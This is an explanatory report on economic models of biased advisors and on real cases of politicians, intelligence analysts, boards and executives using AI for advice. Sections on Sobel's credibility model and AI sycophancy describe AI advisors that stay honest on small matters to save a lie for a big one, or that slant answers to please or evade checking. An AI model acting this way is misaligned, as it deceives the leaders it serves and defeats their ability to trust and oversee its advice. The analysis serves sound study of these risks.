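In 2001 the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed that the value of a second expert depends on whether the two are biased in the same direction. If both want to spend too much, the president gains nothing by also consulting the more biased one. If one wants to spend too much and the other too little, hearing both helps, and a debate in which they can answer each other may reveal the whole truth.

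Advisors can also be more useful when a decision has several parts. Suppose the president must decide how much to spend on the coast and how much on the rivers. One advisor wants to overspend on the coast but has no stake in the rivers, and the other wants to overspend on the rivers but has no stake in the coast. The president can ask each advisor about the part in which it has no stake. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that full honesty is almost always possible when there is more than one advisor and the decision has more than one part, however strong the biases. The right question may be less obvious than in this example. It might be how to divide a budget rather than how large the budget should be.

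The president has to know which way each advisor leans to ask the right questions. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) studies a decision-maker who is unsure of both the direction and the size of the advisors' biases. Advisors can still be fully honest under this uncertainty, but only if the possible biases and the available policies meet certain conditions. In laboratory tests, people learned more from two advisors in this kind of setting, especially when each advisor shared the listener's interests on the relevant question.

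A leader's own research can backfire. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example in which the right answer is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the expert wants the leader to choose the right answer plus 1/3. If she has no information of her own, she can learn from the expert whether the answer is 0. An expert who knows that it is 0 would rather admit this than have her choose 0.75, the midpoint of the other two answers. Her average squared error is then about 0.042.

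If the leader also has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, the expert expects it to pull her back toward the truth. That makes exaggeration safer, and he no longer reveals anything. The clue alone leaves an error of about 0.071, so she would have been better off without it. This result depends on the clue being about the same thing the expert knows. In other models, a leader who knows something different, or can catch an expert in a lie, gets more honest advice.

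### Letting the expert decide

A president who cannot get precise advice could let the advisor choose the amount. In the flood example, the advisor would spend exactly 0.05 too much every time, for an average squared error of 0.0025. That is less than a sixth of the error that remains when the advisor only gives advice. Delegation produces a smaller error than advice until the bias reaches about 0.29, when the president would do just as well to ignore the advisor and spend 0.5.

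Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, also concluded, more generally, that a leader should delegate to a better-informed agent unless the conflict between them is large relative to the leader's uncertainty. He found that keeping a veto usually makes the leader worse off, because an agent who fears a veto again has a reason to distort its proposals.

These results are uncomfortable for anyone who wants a person to make the final decision, but they depend on how the expert behaves before and during the conversation. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to investigate. An expert who will make the decision investigates what matters to them, while one who has to persuade a leader may look for information that is equally useful to both. The leader can then do better by taking advice than by delegating the decision.

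Advice also improves when experts have something to lose by lying, for instance because auditors might catch them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) shows that these experts still exaggerate, because listeners expect it and would take an honest claim to mean something lower. But listeners adjust for the exaggeration, and they learn more when experts have more to lose. In Kartik's main example, once experts have enough to lose, a leader can do better by taking their advice than by delegating the decision to them, however large the conflict of interest.

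### When bias helps and disclosure doesn't

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a biased advisor can be more useful than a neutral one to a leader who already has a strong opinion. Suppose the energy minister thinks there is an 80% chance that the gas plant is better than the power line. A neutral advisor, who picks the better option three times out of four, recommends the line. The minister should then put the chance that the line is better at 43%, so she still chooses the plant. Because the neutral advisor can never change her choice, she has no reason to consult him.

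Another advisor, with about the same information, favors the plant and recommends the line only when the evidence is overwhelming. He recommends the line in 40% of cases where it is better and 5% of cases where the plant is better. If he recommends the line, the chance that it is better rises to 67%, and the minister should change her mind. With his help she makes the right choice 84% of the time instead of 80%. An advisor that wanted to capture her could exploit this by pretending to share her views until it recommended the opposite.

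Disclosing a bias does not always help either. Ming Li and Kristóf Madarász showed that a decision-maker may learn more from an expert when she does not know his bias. As Moreno de Barreda explains, uncertainty about an expert's preferences makes the decision-maker react less to the expert's messages, which can let the expert convey more information. A president who does not know whether an advisor wants to spend too much or too little will respond cautiously to any figure, so the advisor gains less by exaggerating. This does not justify hiding a bias from a leader who suspects none.

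### An advisor that waits

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied an advisor whose motives the listener does not know. The advisor may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the reverse. The advisor and listener deal with each other repeatedly, and after each decision the listener finds out whether the advice was true. A lie exposes the enemy, so the enemy has a reason to tell the truth about small matters and save the lie for a large one.

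Suppose a leader faces two yes-or-no questions, the second ten times as important as the first, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the advisor is a friend and a 20% chance that the advisor is an enemy. On each question, the leader chooses a number from 0 (a firm no) to 1 (a firm yes). The leader's loss is the squared distance between that number and the right answer, multiplied by the question's importance. An enemy gains whatever the leader loses.

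If the leader expects the truth on the first question and the enemy lies, the enemy gains 1. The leader then stops listening and hedges at 0.5 on the second question, which gives the enemy another 2.5, for a total of 3.5. If the enemy tells the truth first, it gains nothing on that question, but the leader still thinks there is an 80% chance that the advisor is a friend. When the enemy lies on the second question, the leader commits 80% of the way to the lie. The enemy gains 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, so it does better by waiting to lie. If the important question came first, the enemy would lie immediately.

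The first answer taught the leader nothing about the advisor, because a friend and an enemy would both have told the truth. This is a problem for the hypothetical politician who came to trust an AI system after its warning about an infrastructure bill proved right. If an advisor can distinguish minor matters from major ones, a long record of good advice on the minor ones is weak evidence that it is a friend.

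The leader still does better by listening to the advisor. The leader gets the first question right, and listening reduces the average loss on the second from 2.5 to 1.6. The advice is true in four cases out of five. In the fifth it is false, and the leader suffers a large loss despite acting sensibly.

German intelligence used a similar method in the Second World War, after it took over part of a Soviet spy network called the Red Orchestra. It kept the radios running and at first sent Moscow accurate and important information, probably to keep Moscow's trust for a later deception.

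A common defense is to start with small stakes and raise them gradually. Kreps (2018), in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, models this as a way for Alice to find out whether a new partner, Bob, will treat her well. This approach can expose an impatient Bob, but a patient enemy will pass every small test.

Experimenters in Paris tested this kind of deception on students. In the basic version, each pair played 20 rounds, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One advisor in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the others were students who gained by misleading their partners. About 28% of the student advisors told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice as many as the standard theory predicts for fully rational players.

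The tactic worked. Among listeners who had seen no lie by the fifth round, 57% had grown steadily more trusting and remained so when it mattered most, while 24% turned cautious. In another version, where the experimenters told listeners what the advisors stood to gain, the tactic still worked in the first two games but gave advisors no clear advantage from the third game on. People can learn over repeated games to expect a betrayal, but a president may face only one decision with such high stakes.

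Reputation also does little to prevent lies that nobody can prove. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2020) had experts make announcements to investors in a repeated game. Experts with a reputation to protect told fewer lies that investors could detect afterward, but just as many deniable ones.

### Yes-men

An advisor with no stake in the decision can still distort its advice to please the person who judges it. In 1993 the economist Canice Prendergast published a theory of "yes men" in which a boss who cannot measure a subordinate's work directly judges it by comparing it with the boss's own opinion. If the subordinate's evidence points to 60 but the boss seems to think the answer is 40, a report of 50 will look more competent than a report of 60. This can happen even when the boss sincerely wants the truth. Bosses could stop rewarding agreement, but then subordinates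 would have less reason to work hard on their reports.

AI companies face a related problem. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a user who knows how reliable a company says its AI system is in general, but not how reliable it is on her own subject. The company wants the system to look just as reliable on that subject. A well-informed system will often reach surprising conclusions, whereas a poorly informed one has little reason to depart from what people already think. A weak system can therefore look stronger by exaggerating how far its conclusions differ from the user's expectations, rather than by flattering her. If a minister expects a policy to save 10% and the system's best estimate is 14%, it might answer 16%.

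How the minister checks the answers can reverse this. If she checks them all equally often, the system still exaggerates, but less. If she mostly checks answers that surprise her, the less surprising answer of 12% becomes safer for a weak system than 16%, because a check is likely to reveal its errors. The system's answers then move toward what she already believed. Nobody in the model rewards agreement, and the system benefits from it only because agreeable answers get less scrutiny.

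If the user checked agreeable answers as often as surprising ones, some exaggeration would replace this sycophancy. Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy. Their model assumes that the company deliberately chooses how its system turns evidence into answers and that the user knows the rule. Real sycophancy may come more from training than from such a choice. But the model can explain why sycophancy seems to vary by topic. Cheng and Reshidi cite a study in which AI systems gave in to a self-described expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics.

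### The prosecutor's investigation

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's theory of Bayesian persuasion (2011) concerns an advisor who cannot lie about the evidence but can choose how to gather it. In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge would convict nobody without an investigation and 30% of defendants with a perfect one.

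The prosecutor does better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and so knows that each of these 60 has only an even chance of being guilty. That is enough to convict, so the judge convicts them all. The investigation raises the conviction rate from zero to 60%, but the judge is still right in only 70 cases out of 100, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

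A stricter judge would get better evidence. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 75% likely, the prosecutor would have to design an investigation that implicated just 10 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones. Students in a laboratory version of the problem behaved similarly, giving more information to listeners who demanded more.

The theory fits AI advisors fairly well, because a company cannot consider each minister's question as it arrives but can decide in training how its system will turn evidence into answers. Such a process produced the minister's two-page summary, which also contained no false statement. However, the judge in the example knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, while most ministers know very little about how a company trained the system they use.

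### More honest and more trusting than theory predicts

Laboratory tests support the main idea of the Crawford-Sobel model but not its details. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006) found that people passed on less information as their interests diverged, as the model predicts. But senders revealed more, and receivers relied on their messages more, than the model predicts. Senders in such experiments tend to add something to the true number, which an alert receiver can subtract. They rarely give the vague ranges that the model predicts.

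One possible explanation was that most experiments allowed only numbers as messages, which makes it awkward to be vague. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested this with 74 people, mostly students. The sender saw a number between −100 and 100, and the receiver tried to guess it. The sender wanted the guess to be too high, by 80 in some rounds and by 40 in others. In theory, the receiver should learn nothing when the bias is 80, and only whether the number is below −80 when the bias is 40.

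Some senders could give only a number, while others could type whatever they liked. Receivers in both groups learned far more than the theory allows, and they learned more from text than from numbers. The correlation between the true number and the receiver's guess was 0.47 with numbers and 0.64 with text. Text also made both sides better off on average, but senders got most of the benefit. When the bias was 80, senders earned about $1.16 more with text than with numbers, while receivers earned only about 14 cents more, a difference that could easily be chance.

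This matters for AI advisors because they communicate in text. People may reveal more than theory predicts partly because they dislike lying, so listeners used to dealing with such people have some reason to be trusting. An AI advisor may not be reluctant to lie, or may be more reluctant than most people if its developer trained it well. A leader who trusted a dishonest system as they would a person would be easy to mislead.

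### Unknown bias, changing aims and many listeners

The president in the Crawford-Sobel example knows the advisor's bias and can therefore discount the advice. A leader with an AI advisor may wrongly believe it is unbiased and take every figure at face value. If the president did the same, an advisor with a bias of 0.05 would get the president to spend 0.05 too much nearly every time.

In this model, such capture would do less damage than suspicion. The president's average squared error would be at most 0.0025, compared with 0.016 for a president who knows about the bias and gets only vague advice. A small hidden bias in an otherwise excellent advisor may therefore do little harm in any one decision. The danger is that a president who does not suspect a small bias will also miss a large one.

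The advisor in Sobel's theory of credibility is either a friend or an enemy throughout. An AI advisor's aims can change when its developer releases a new version or alters its instructions, and a leader may trust the new version based only on the old one's record.

Sobel's enemy also has to remember its record and wait for the right moment. An AI system with no memory of earlier conversations cannot carry out a plan like that. But it could have the same effect without planning anything, if training had disposed it to answer honestly except when a question seemed important enough.

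Most of these models also have a single listener, whereas a popular AI system advises millions of people. If someone proved that a company had slanted its advice to one minister, the company could lose customers everywhere, so it has a stronger reason to be honest than most human advisors do. That reason is weakest when nobody can prove the slant, as with Tergiman and Villeval's experts. A system can also give honest answers to almost everyone and slanted ones to a single minister, who can't see what the others received.

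## Which political leaders and officials use AI for advice?

Heads of government in Sweden, South Korea and the United States have said that they use AI, and many less senior politicians and officials use it to look things up, write drafts or analyze intelligence. The public evidence is fairly good on who uses these systems but poor on what difference they make. None of the well-known cases shows a president or prime minister changing a decision because of an AI system's answer. In the case with the most serious known effect, a US intelligence analyst relied on a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo, and the military was preparing to board the ship when officials noticed the error.

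"Using AI" can mean different things. A minister might ask a chatbot what a law covers, have it draft a letter, ask it for arguments in favor of a decision she has already made, or do what it recommends. She defers to it only in the last case. The chatbot still has some influence when she uses it to look things up or draft text, while asking it for supporting arguments is more likely to make her surer of her decision than to change it.

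### What politicians say about themselves

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a "second opinion". Min's *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* quotes the examples he gave: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Critics replied that Swedes had elected him, not ChatGPT. His press secretary said that he used the chatbots as a sounding board and gave them no security-sensitive information.

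Asking a chatbot for the opposite view is sensible because chatbots tend to agree with their users, but the chatbot then determines what counts as the opposite of a plan. In his remarks, Kristersson did not link the answers to any particular policy.

In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, publicly shared a response from Google's Gemini that supported his position in a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. His office said he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Na Kyung-won, an opposition legislator, then consulted Gemini herself and received a warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify the officials' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. She accused Lee of wording his question to get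 the answer he wanted.

Lee's office described the president as looking something up, while Na described him as seeking support for a view he already held. The two answers alone cannot settle which account is right. Han quotes researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who point out that chatbots can respond differently even to identical questions, so conflicting answers do not prove that anyone slanted a question. To find out, someone would have to put both versions to Gemini many times. If Na is right, Gemini probably had little effect on Lee's opinion but gave him support that seemed nonpartisan.

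Donald Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One in September 2026, "I use AI. Yes, I do," but when they asked how, he said he did not want to tell them.

Some members of Congress are more open. Senator Tommy Tuberville, a Republican from Alabama, told The Washington Post in August 2026 that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public health insurance programs. Looking things up this way may well leave him better informed, but he votes on both programs, and it is hard to check a chatbot's sources in a car.

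Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, defended her staff's use of AI after text generated by Anthropic's Claude ended up by mistake in the summary of an amendment to a defense bill. The mistake is better evidence of AI use than most interviews because she did not choose to reveal it. It also suggests that nobody read the summary closely before it went out, although the summary does not change what the amendment would do.

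The Scottish MP Graham Leadbitter wrote in a newspaper column that AI helps him get through dense reading and gives him "a good basis to work from" for speeches. He chooses the subject and the evidence, and checks that the result fits what he wants to achieve. Olle Thorell, a Social Democrat in Sweden's parliament, used ChatGPT in 2024 to write 180 written questions to ministers. Ministers must answer such questions within a set time, so his use of ChatGPT had an unusually clear effect on how the government spent its working hours, without ChatGPT needing to persuade anyone. Critics complained that he was overburdening ministers' staff.

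These statements are good evidence that the politicians use AI, since several of them drew criticism for saying so. They are weaker evidence of how they use it, because politicians have a strong incentive to describe a chatbot as a research tool or a sounding board, and one who had started to defer to it might not notice.

### A minister's released questions

Records of actual conversations avoid this problem. The best-known example is the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which New Scientist obtained through a freedom of information request in March 2025. He had asked the chatbot to explain terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter". He had also asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and why British businesses were so slow to adopt AI.

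The first two requests are harmless. The third is a policy question within Kyle's own job, and he put it to a product whose maker earns more when businesses adopt AI. ChatGPT gave him a list of ten obstacles, including a lack of government support. The answer is reasonable, and a neutral economist might have given it, but an AI company's lobbyist would have given it too. Kyle's department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he regularly received from officials, and the released records cannot show whether the list affected any policy.

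AI companies also hold such records, and sometimes publish what they find. CNN reported on an OpenAI investigation into a Chinese operative who had used ChatGPT mostly to keep notes on a covert campaign against critics of China's Communist Party, while other tools produced much of the campaign's content. The operative described a plan to fake a dissident's death with a phony obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Investigators matched this to false rumors of a dissident's death that had spread online in 2023. The case shows how much an official can reveal to a foreign company by using its chatbot for routine work.

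### Trump, Grok and Nicolás Maduro

The case closest to advice on a major decision rests on accounts from unnamed officials. In October 2026, Time reported that Elon Musk returned to the Oval Office for a secret meeting in December 2025, at which Trump spent hours asking Grok, Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy. At the time, Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were smuggling drugs. According to Time's account, quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. In January 2026, US forces seized Maduro on Trump's orders.

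Time's account of Grok's answer comes from one official who was in the room. The magazine has not published a transcript, so outsiders cannot check how Trump worded the question or see the rest of Grok's output.

On October 28 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump to ask whether he had really sought Grok's advice on his official duties (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They told him that every question he or his staff had put to a chatbot for official purposes, and every answer, was a presidential record that he had to preserve. They also asked for a briefing by November 11, according to *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026). Because they were in the minority party, they could not compel him to provide one.

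Raskin and Garcia objected that Trump had consulted Grok but not Congress before the military operation to capture Maduro. They also argued that AI companies can manipulate their chatbots, and pointed out that Musk had adjusted Grok to make its answers less "politically correct". They noted that Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies. Those interests are a reason to worry about who might learn of the operation in advance, but they don't explain slanted advice, because an owner who wanted to please China would have had Grok discourage the capture.

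The White House did not confirm or deny the conversation. An official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). The article also reports that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

Several details suggest that Grok's influence was small. Trump was already using force against Venezuela, and he himself raised the idea of capturing Maduro. Maduro's unpopularity was common knowledge, and any specialist on the region would probably have mentioned it. Trump's question did not address harder issues, such as who would govern Venezuela afterward. Grok therefore more likely encouraged a president who was already inclined to act than gave him the idea.

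The conversation may have had more effect on Trump's opinion of Grok. After Maduro's capture, celebrations broke out in the streets, and officials told Time that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. He was judging it by one correct answer to a question that many people would have got right.

Trump was consulting Grok in the company of Musk, who owned it. In July 2025, Grok had looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, and it is not known whether it was still doing so. If Musk had wanted to influence Trump that day, he could have done so without Grok.

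### Speeches and telltale phrases

In November 2026 a passenger on a train photographed an aide to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make Burnham's speech to the Welsh Labour conference "a little more emotive", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*. Downing Street replied that Burnham writes most of his own speeches and that the aide had only sought feedback on a finished draft. The final version did not include ChatGPT's suggestions, according to the Press Association report cited in New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026).

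Макс Консалтинг's *The Mail on Sunday* (2026), a Russian-language account of the original newspaper story, gives a weak reason to doubt that denial. ChatGPT reportedly suggested that Burnham mention workers' clubs, choirs and the loss of industry, and he did talk about the damage Margaret Thatcher's government did to industrial areas in the 1980s. But a Labour leader speaking in Wales could easily have raised that subject without a chatbot's suggestion.

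The photographs are better evidence that AI can influence what a leader says through staff. A prime minister who never opens a chatbot may still read out sentences that one wrote, perhaps without knowing it. In this case the request was about tone, but an aide could as easily have asked which promises to include.

Without direct evidence such as a photograph, observers have to guess from a politician's style whether they used AI. In 2025 journalists noticed that British MPs were beginning speeches with "I rise to speak" much more often than before. The phrase is common in the US Congress, and ChatGPT often produces it. The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat mocked his colleagues in the House of Commons for using it.

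Counts of such phrases can suggest that AI drafting has become common in a parliament, but they cannot identify who is doing it. The 335 new MPs elected in July 2024 may have copied one another's openings. People also pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without reading from its drafts. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that words ChatGPT favors, such as "delve", became more common in recorded talks after its release. Even when a chatbot wrote the entire speech, it may express a position the speaker has long held.

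### Cabinet seats for AI systems

Two governments have given AI systems formal roles. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. Its work would include analyzing decisions and giving technical advice. Because an advisory member has no power to decide, the system's influence would depend on how ministers used its analysis, which they do in private.

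Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella a minister in September 2025. Diella had previously helped citizens obtain documents from a government website. Rama said it would take over decisions on public contracts and make them free of corruption, but the decree that created the post made Rama responsible for how Diella worked. In December, Albanian prosecutors had the director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts. The suspicion concerned people at the agency and not Diella's own decisions, but the developers of an AI system can still have family or friends they want to favor.

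An AI system's official title is a poor guide to its influence. Diella's appointment drew protests in parliament and worldwide press coverage, while Trump's session with Grok stayed secret for about ten months.

Surveys and trials of public employees show more about how common AI tools are than about whether officials defer to them. In a British government trial published in June 2025, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Public servants in a Pennsylvania pilot saved about 95 minutes a day, according to OpenAI, which offered ChatGPT to the whole US federal workforce in August 2025. The European Commission has had its own AI tool for drafting and summarizing since 2024. The time-savings figures don't measure whether officials missed something important by reading a summary, as they may have. They also mostly describe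 ordinary staff, who prepare the papers that ministers read.

### Intelligence and a Chinese ship

Intelligence agencies used generative AI before most politicians had heard of it. Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power used it in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, to summarize evidence for a US operation named Sable Spear. The company later predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80% certainty, but one success is hard to judge without a list of its other forecasts. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that faster intelligence work using AI was making possible missions that could not have happened years ago (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026).

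An analyst in Bradley's command made the most serious error known so far. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report during that spring's war with Iran warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) sets out how the mistake happened. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI a second time, to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered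 the error. The military called off the operation.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because commanders are used to trusting documents in the official format, while a chatbot's answer on a screen invites some doubt. When the claim reached them, they had no obvious sign that a chatbot was involved. They trusted a report whose author had deferred to a chatbot, and nobody in charge of the operation had chosen to take an AI system's advice.

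This error was not capture, because it happened once and there is no sign that it served the aims of the system or its maker. Human analysts have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and followed it for weeks. When inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port, they found none.

The account comes from four anonymous sources. One said the false report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have responded. Lillis and Cohen could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to their questions, and US Central Command gave no immediate comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board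 China ship* (2026). Still, the sources described specific steps by a specific command, which makes the story more solid than a general claim that AI influenced the war.

Raskin and Garcia's letter also cites a Bloomberg report on a US strike that hit an Iranian elementary school and killed at least 123 children. The report blamed the strike partly on the military's "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology". The Korea Times treats this as an allegation and adds that neither the strike nor the ship incident shows that Grok was involved.

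In another case, AI advice went against the leadership's interests. After US forces killed two survivors of an earlier strike on a boat, someone with access to a US military chatbot described the scenario to it and posted its answer on Reddit. The chatbot called the order to kill the survivors "unambiguously illegal" and said that a service member would have to disobey it. A journalist then found a military source who had received a similar answer, according to Futurism's *Strike One*. Both users asked too late for the answers to affect the strike, but a soldier who asked the same question beforehand would have received advice that few junior officers would dare to give.

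## How do boards and chief executives use AI in strategic decisions?

Company directors use AI mostly for reading and writing, and much less often for planning strategy. Chief executives are harder to study, but a court has published a detailed account of one who followed a chatbot's advice. In experiments, AI advice has sometimes improved managers' plans and sometimes only made the managers more confident.

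### What directors do with AI

*AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) surveyed 777 board members in January and February 2026. About 20% of those who answered the question used AI often in their board work, 38% used it occasionally, and 16% were experimenting with it. Among users, 43% drafted messages with it and 40% used it to read or summarize board papers in advance. Only 24% used it to analyze financial reports and 19% to plan strategic scenarios. Three in ten said it helped them ask questions in meetings.

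Of the respondents, 53% were comfortable with AI as decision support and 13% with AI as a decision-maker. But a director who opposes letting AI make decisions may still base a vote on its summary, as the energy minister did. Few respondents seemed worried about this. About 70% were concerned about confidentiality and 41% about bias, but only 22% were concerned about becoming dependent on AI, the lowest share for any concern listed.

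The survey probably overstates how common AI use is on Norwegian boards. Respondents volunteered, 57% of them used AI every day, and a company that sells board software helped run the study. Many also sat on the boards of charities and housing cooperatives, whose decisions are very different from those of large companies.

Other surveys give very different figures, partly because their questions differ. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82% of 104 directors of US public companies had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months. That figure would include a director who had asked a chatbot a single question. About 30% had used it to summarize board papers. OnBoard (2026), which sells board software, reports that 92% of directors are "using AI for board work".

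Deloitte's *Board use of AI* draws on a survey of members of the Society for Corporate Governance, many of whom organize board meetings rather than vote in them. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) reports that most of these members did not know whether their directors used AI tools. This is plausible because 82% of the AI users in the Norwegian survey relied on public tools such as ChatGPT, and only 23% of respondents said their organization provided AI tools for board work. A company that wants to check whether an AI advisor is slanting its board's decisions might first have to find out which one its directors use.

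The use of AI in strategic decisions has probably grown quickly. INSEAD Knowledge reports that when researchers interviewed more than 50 board chairs and other board leaders at companies such as Nestlé and Shell in mid-2024, very few had made AI part of their board work. A few had used it to test assumptions during discussions.

### AI systems in the boardroom

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests in treatments for age-related diseases, named a program called VITAL the sixth member of its board. VITAL searched large amounts of data on life sciences companies and recommended investments. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL also voted on them, like any other member. A program cannot legally be a company director in Hong Kong, so the vote counted only if the human directors chose to honor it.

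Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member* suggested that the firm may have appointed the program, VITAL, to get media attention. *At the crossroads of people and technology* (Landenberger, 2019) reports that in 2019 the firm still credited VITAL with making better decisions than the board's human members. It is unclear what became of VITAL after that.

International Holding Company (IHC), the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in February 2024 that an AI system called Aiden Insight would take an observer's seat on its board. The Emirati AI company G42 developed the system with Microsoft. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) called it the first AI board member in the Middle East, but IHC described it as a "non-voting observer" after the system's first meeting that May.

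In 2025, IHC publicized a second version of the system, which advised the board to invest its capital with discipline, keep growing in priority sectors, and watch its exposure to technology and energy. The same advice would suit almost any conglomerate. The system also recommended using its own insights throughout IHC's governance, which may be sensible but also benefits the system's supplier.

### A takeover plan from ChatGPT

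The best record of a chief executive acting on AI advice is the March 2026 Delaware judgment in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026). Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, kept control of its operations, and Krafton could fire them only for cause. In May 2025, Krafton's finance team projected that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger a further payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying it would make him look like a "pushover".

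On June 2 a colleague warned Kim that firing the three men for cause would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also told him that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". He kept asking, and at ChatGPT's suggestion he formed a task force to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. ChatGPT also wrote a strategy in case the talks failed. It recommended telling fans that the dispute was about quality, securing the rights to publish the game online, and preparing material for a legal defense.

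The judge found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" over the next month. Krafton fired Gill and the founders on July 1. The judge ruled that the firings broke the contract, reinstated Gill and gave the studio more time to earn the payment. The two sides later settled. Gill stepped down, and the game's developers will receive larger bonuses, according to Wilson's *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*.

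Kim already wanted to avoid the payment and ChatGPT helped him try, so this was not capture. A human consultant might have suggested the same tactics, and Krafton's managers and lawyers carried them out. But Kim had already heard a colleague's warning and ChatGPT's first answer, both of them honest. It is hard to get around a colleague who keeps saying no, but Kim only had to give ChatGPT a different task and it produced a plan.

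### Experiments with managers

In an experiment published in Harvard Business Review in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the AI chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and asked for a second forecast.

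Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their share price forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. Consulting ChatGPT made the forecasts less accurate than before, and peer discussion made them more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the peer groups became less likely to do so.

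The finding on optimism is more convincing than the finding on accuracy, which depended on how one company's share price happened to move. Optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if Nvidia's shares had soared. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, which many newer systems can look up. The experiment compared ChatGPT with discussion, so it cannot show how either group would have done against people who reconsidered their forecasts alone. No participants consulted ChatGPT and then debated its answer with colleagues, as a sensible board would.

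Still, there is a plausible reason for the optimism. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models predict that recent trends in share prices will continue, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. Nvidia's price had been rising steeply, so a model with this tendency would have encouraged executives to expect further rises.

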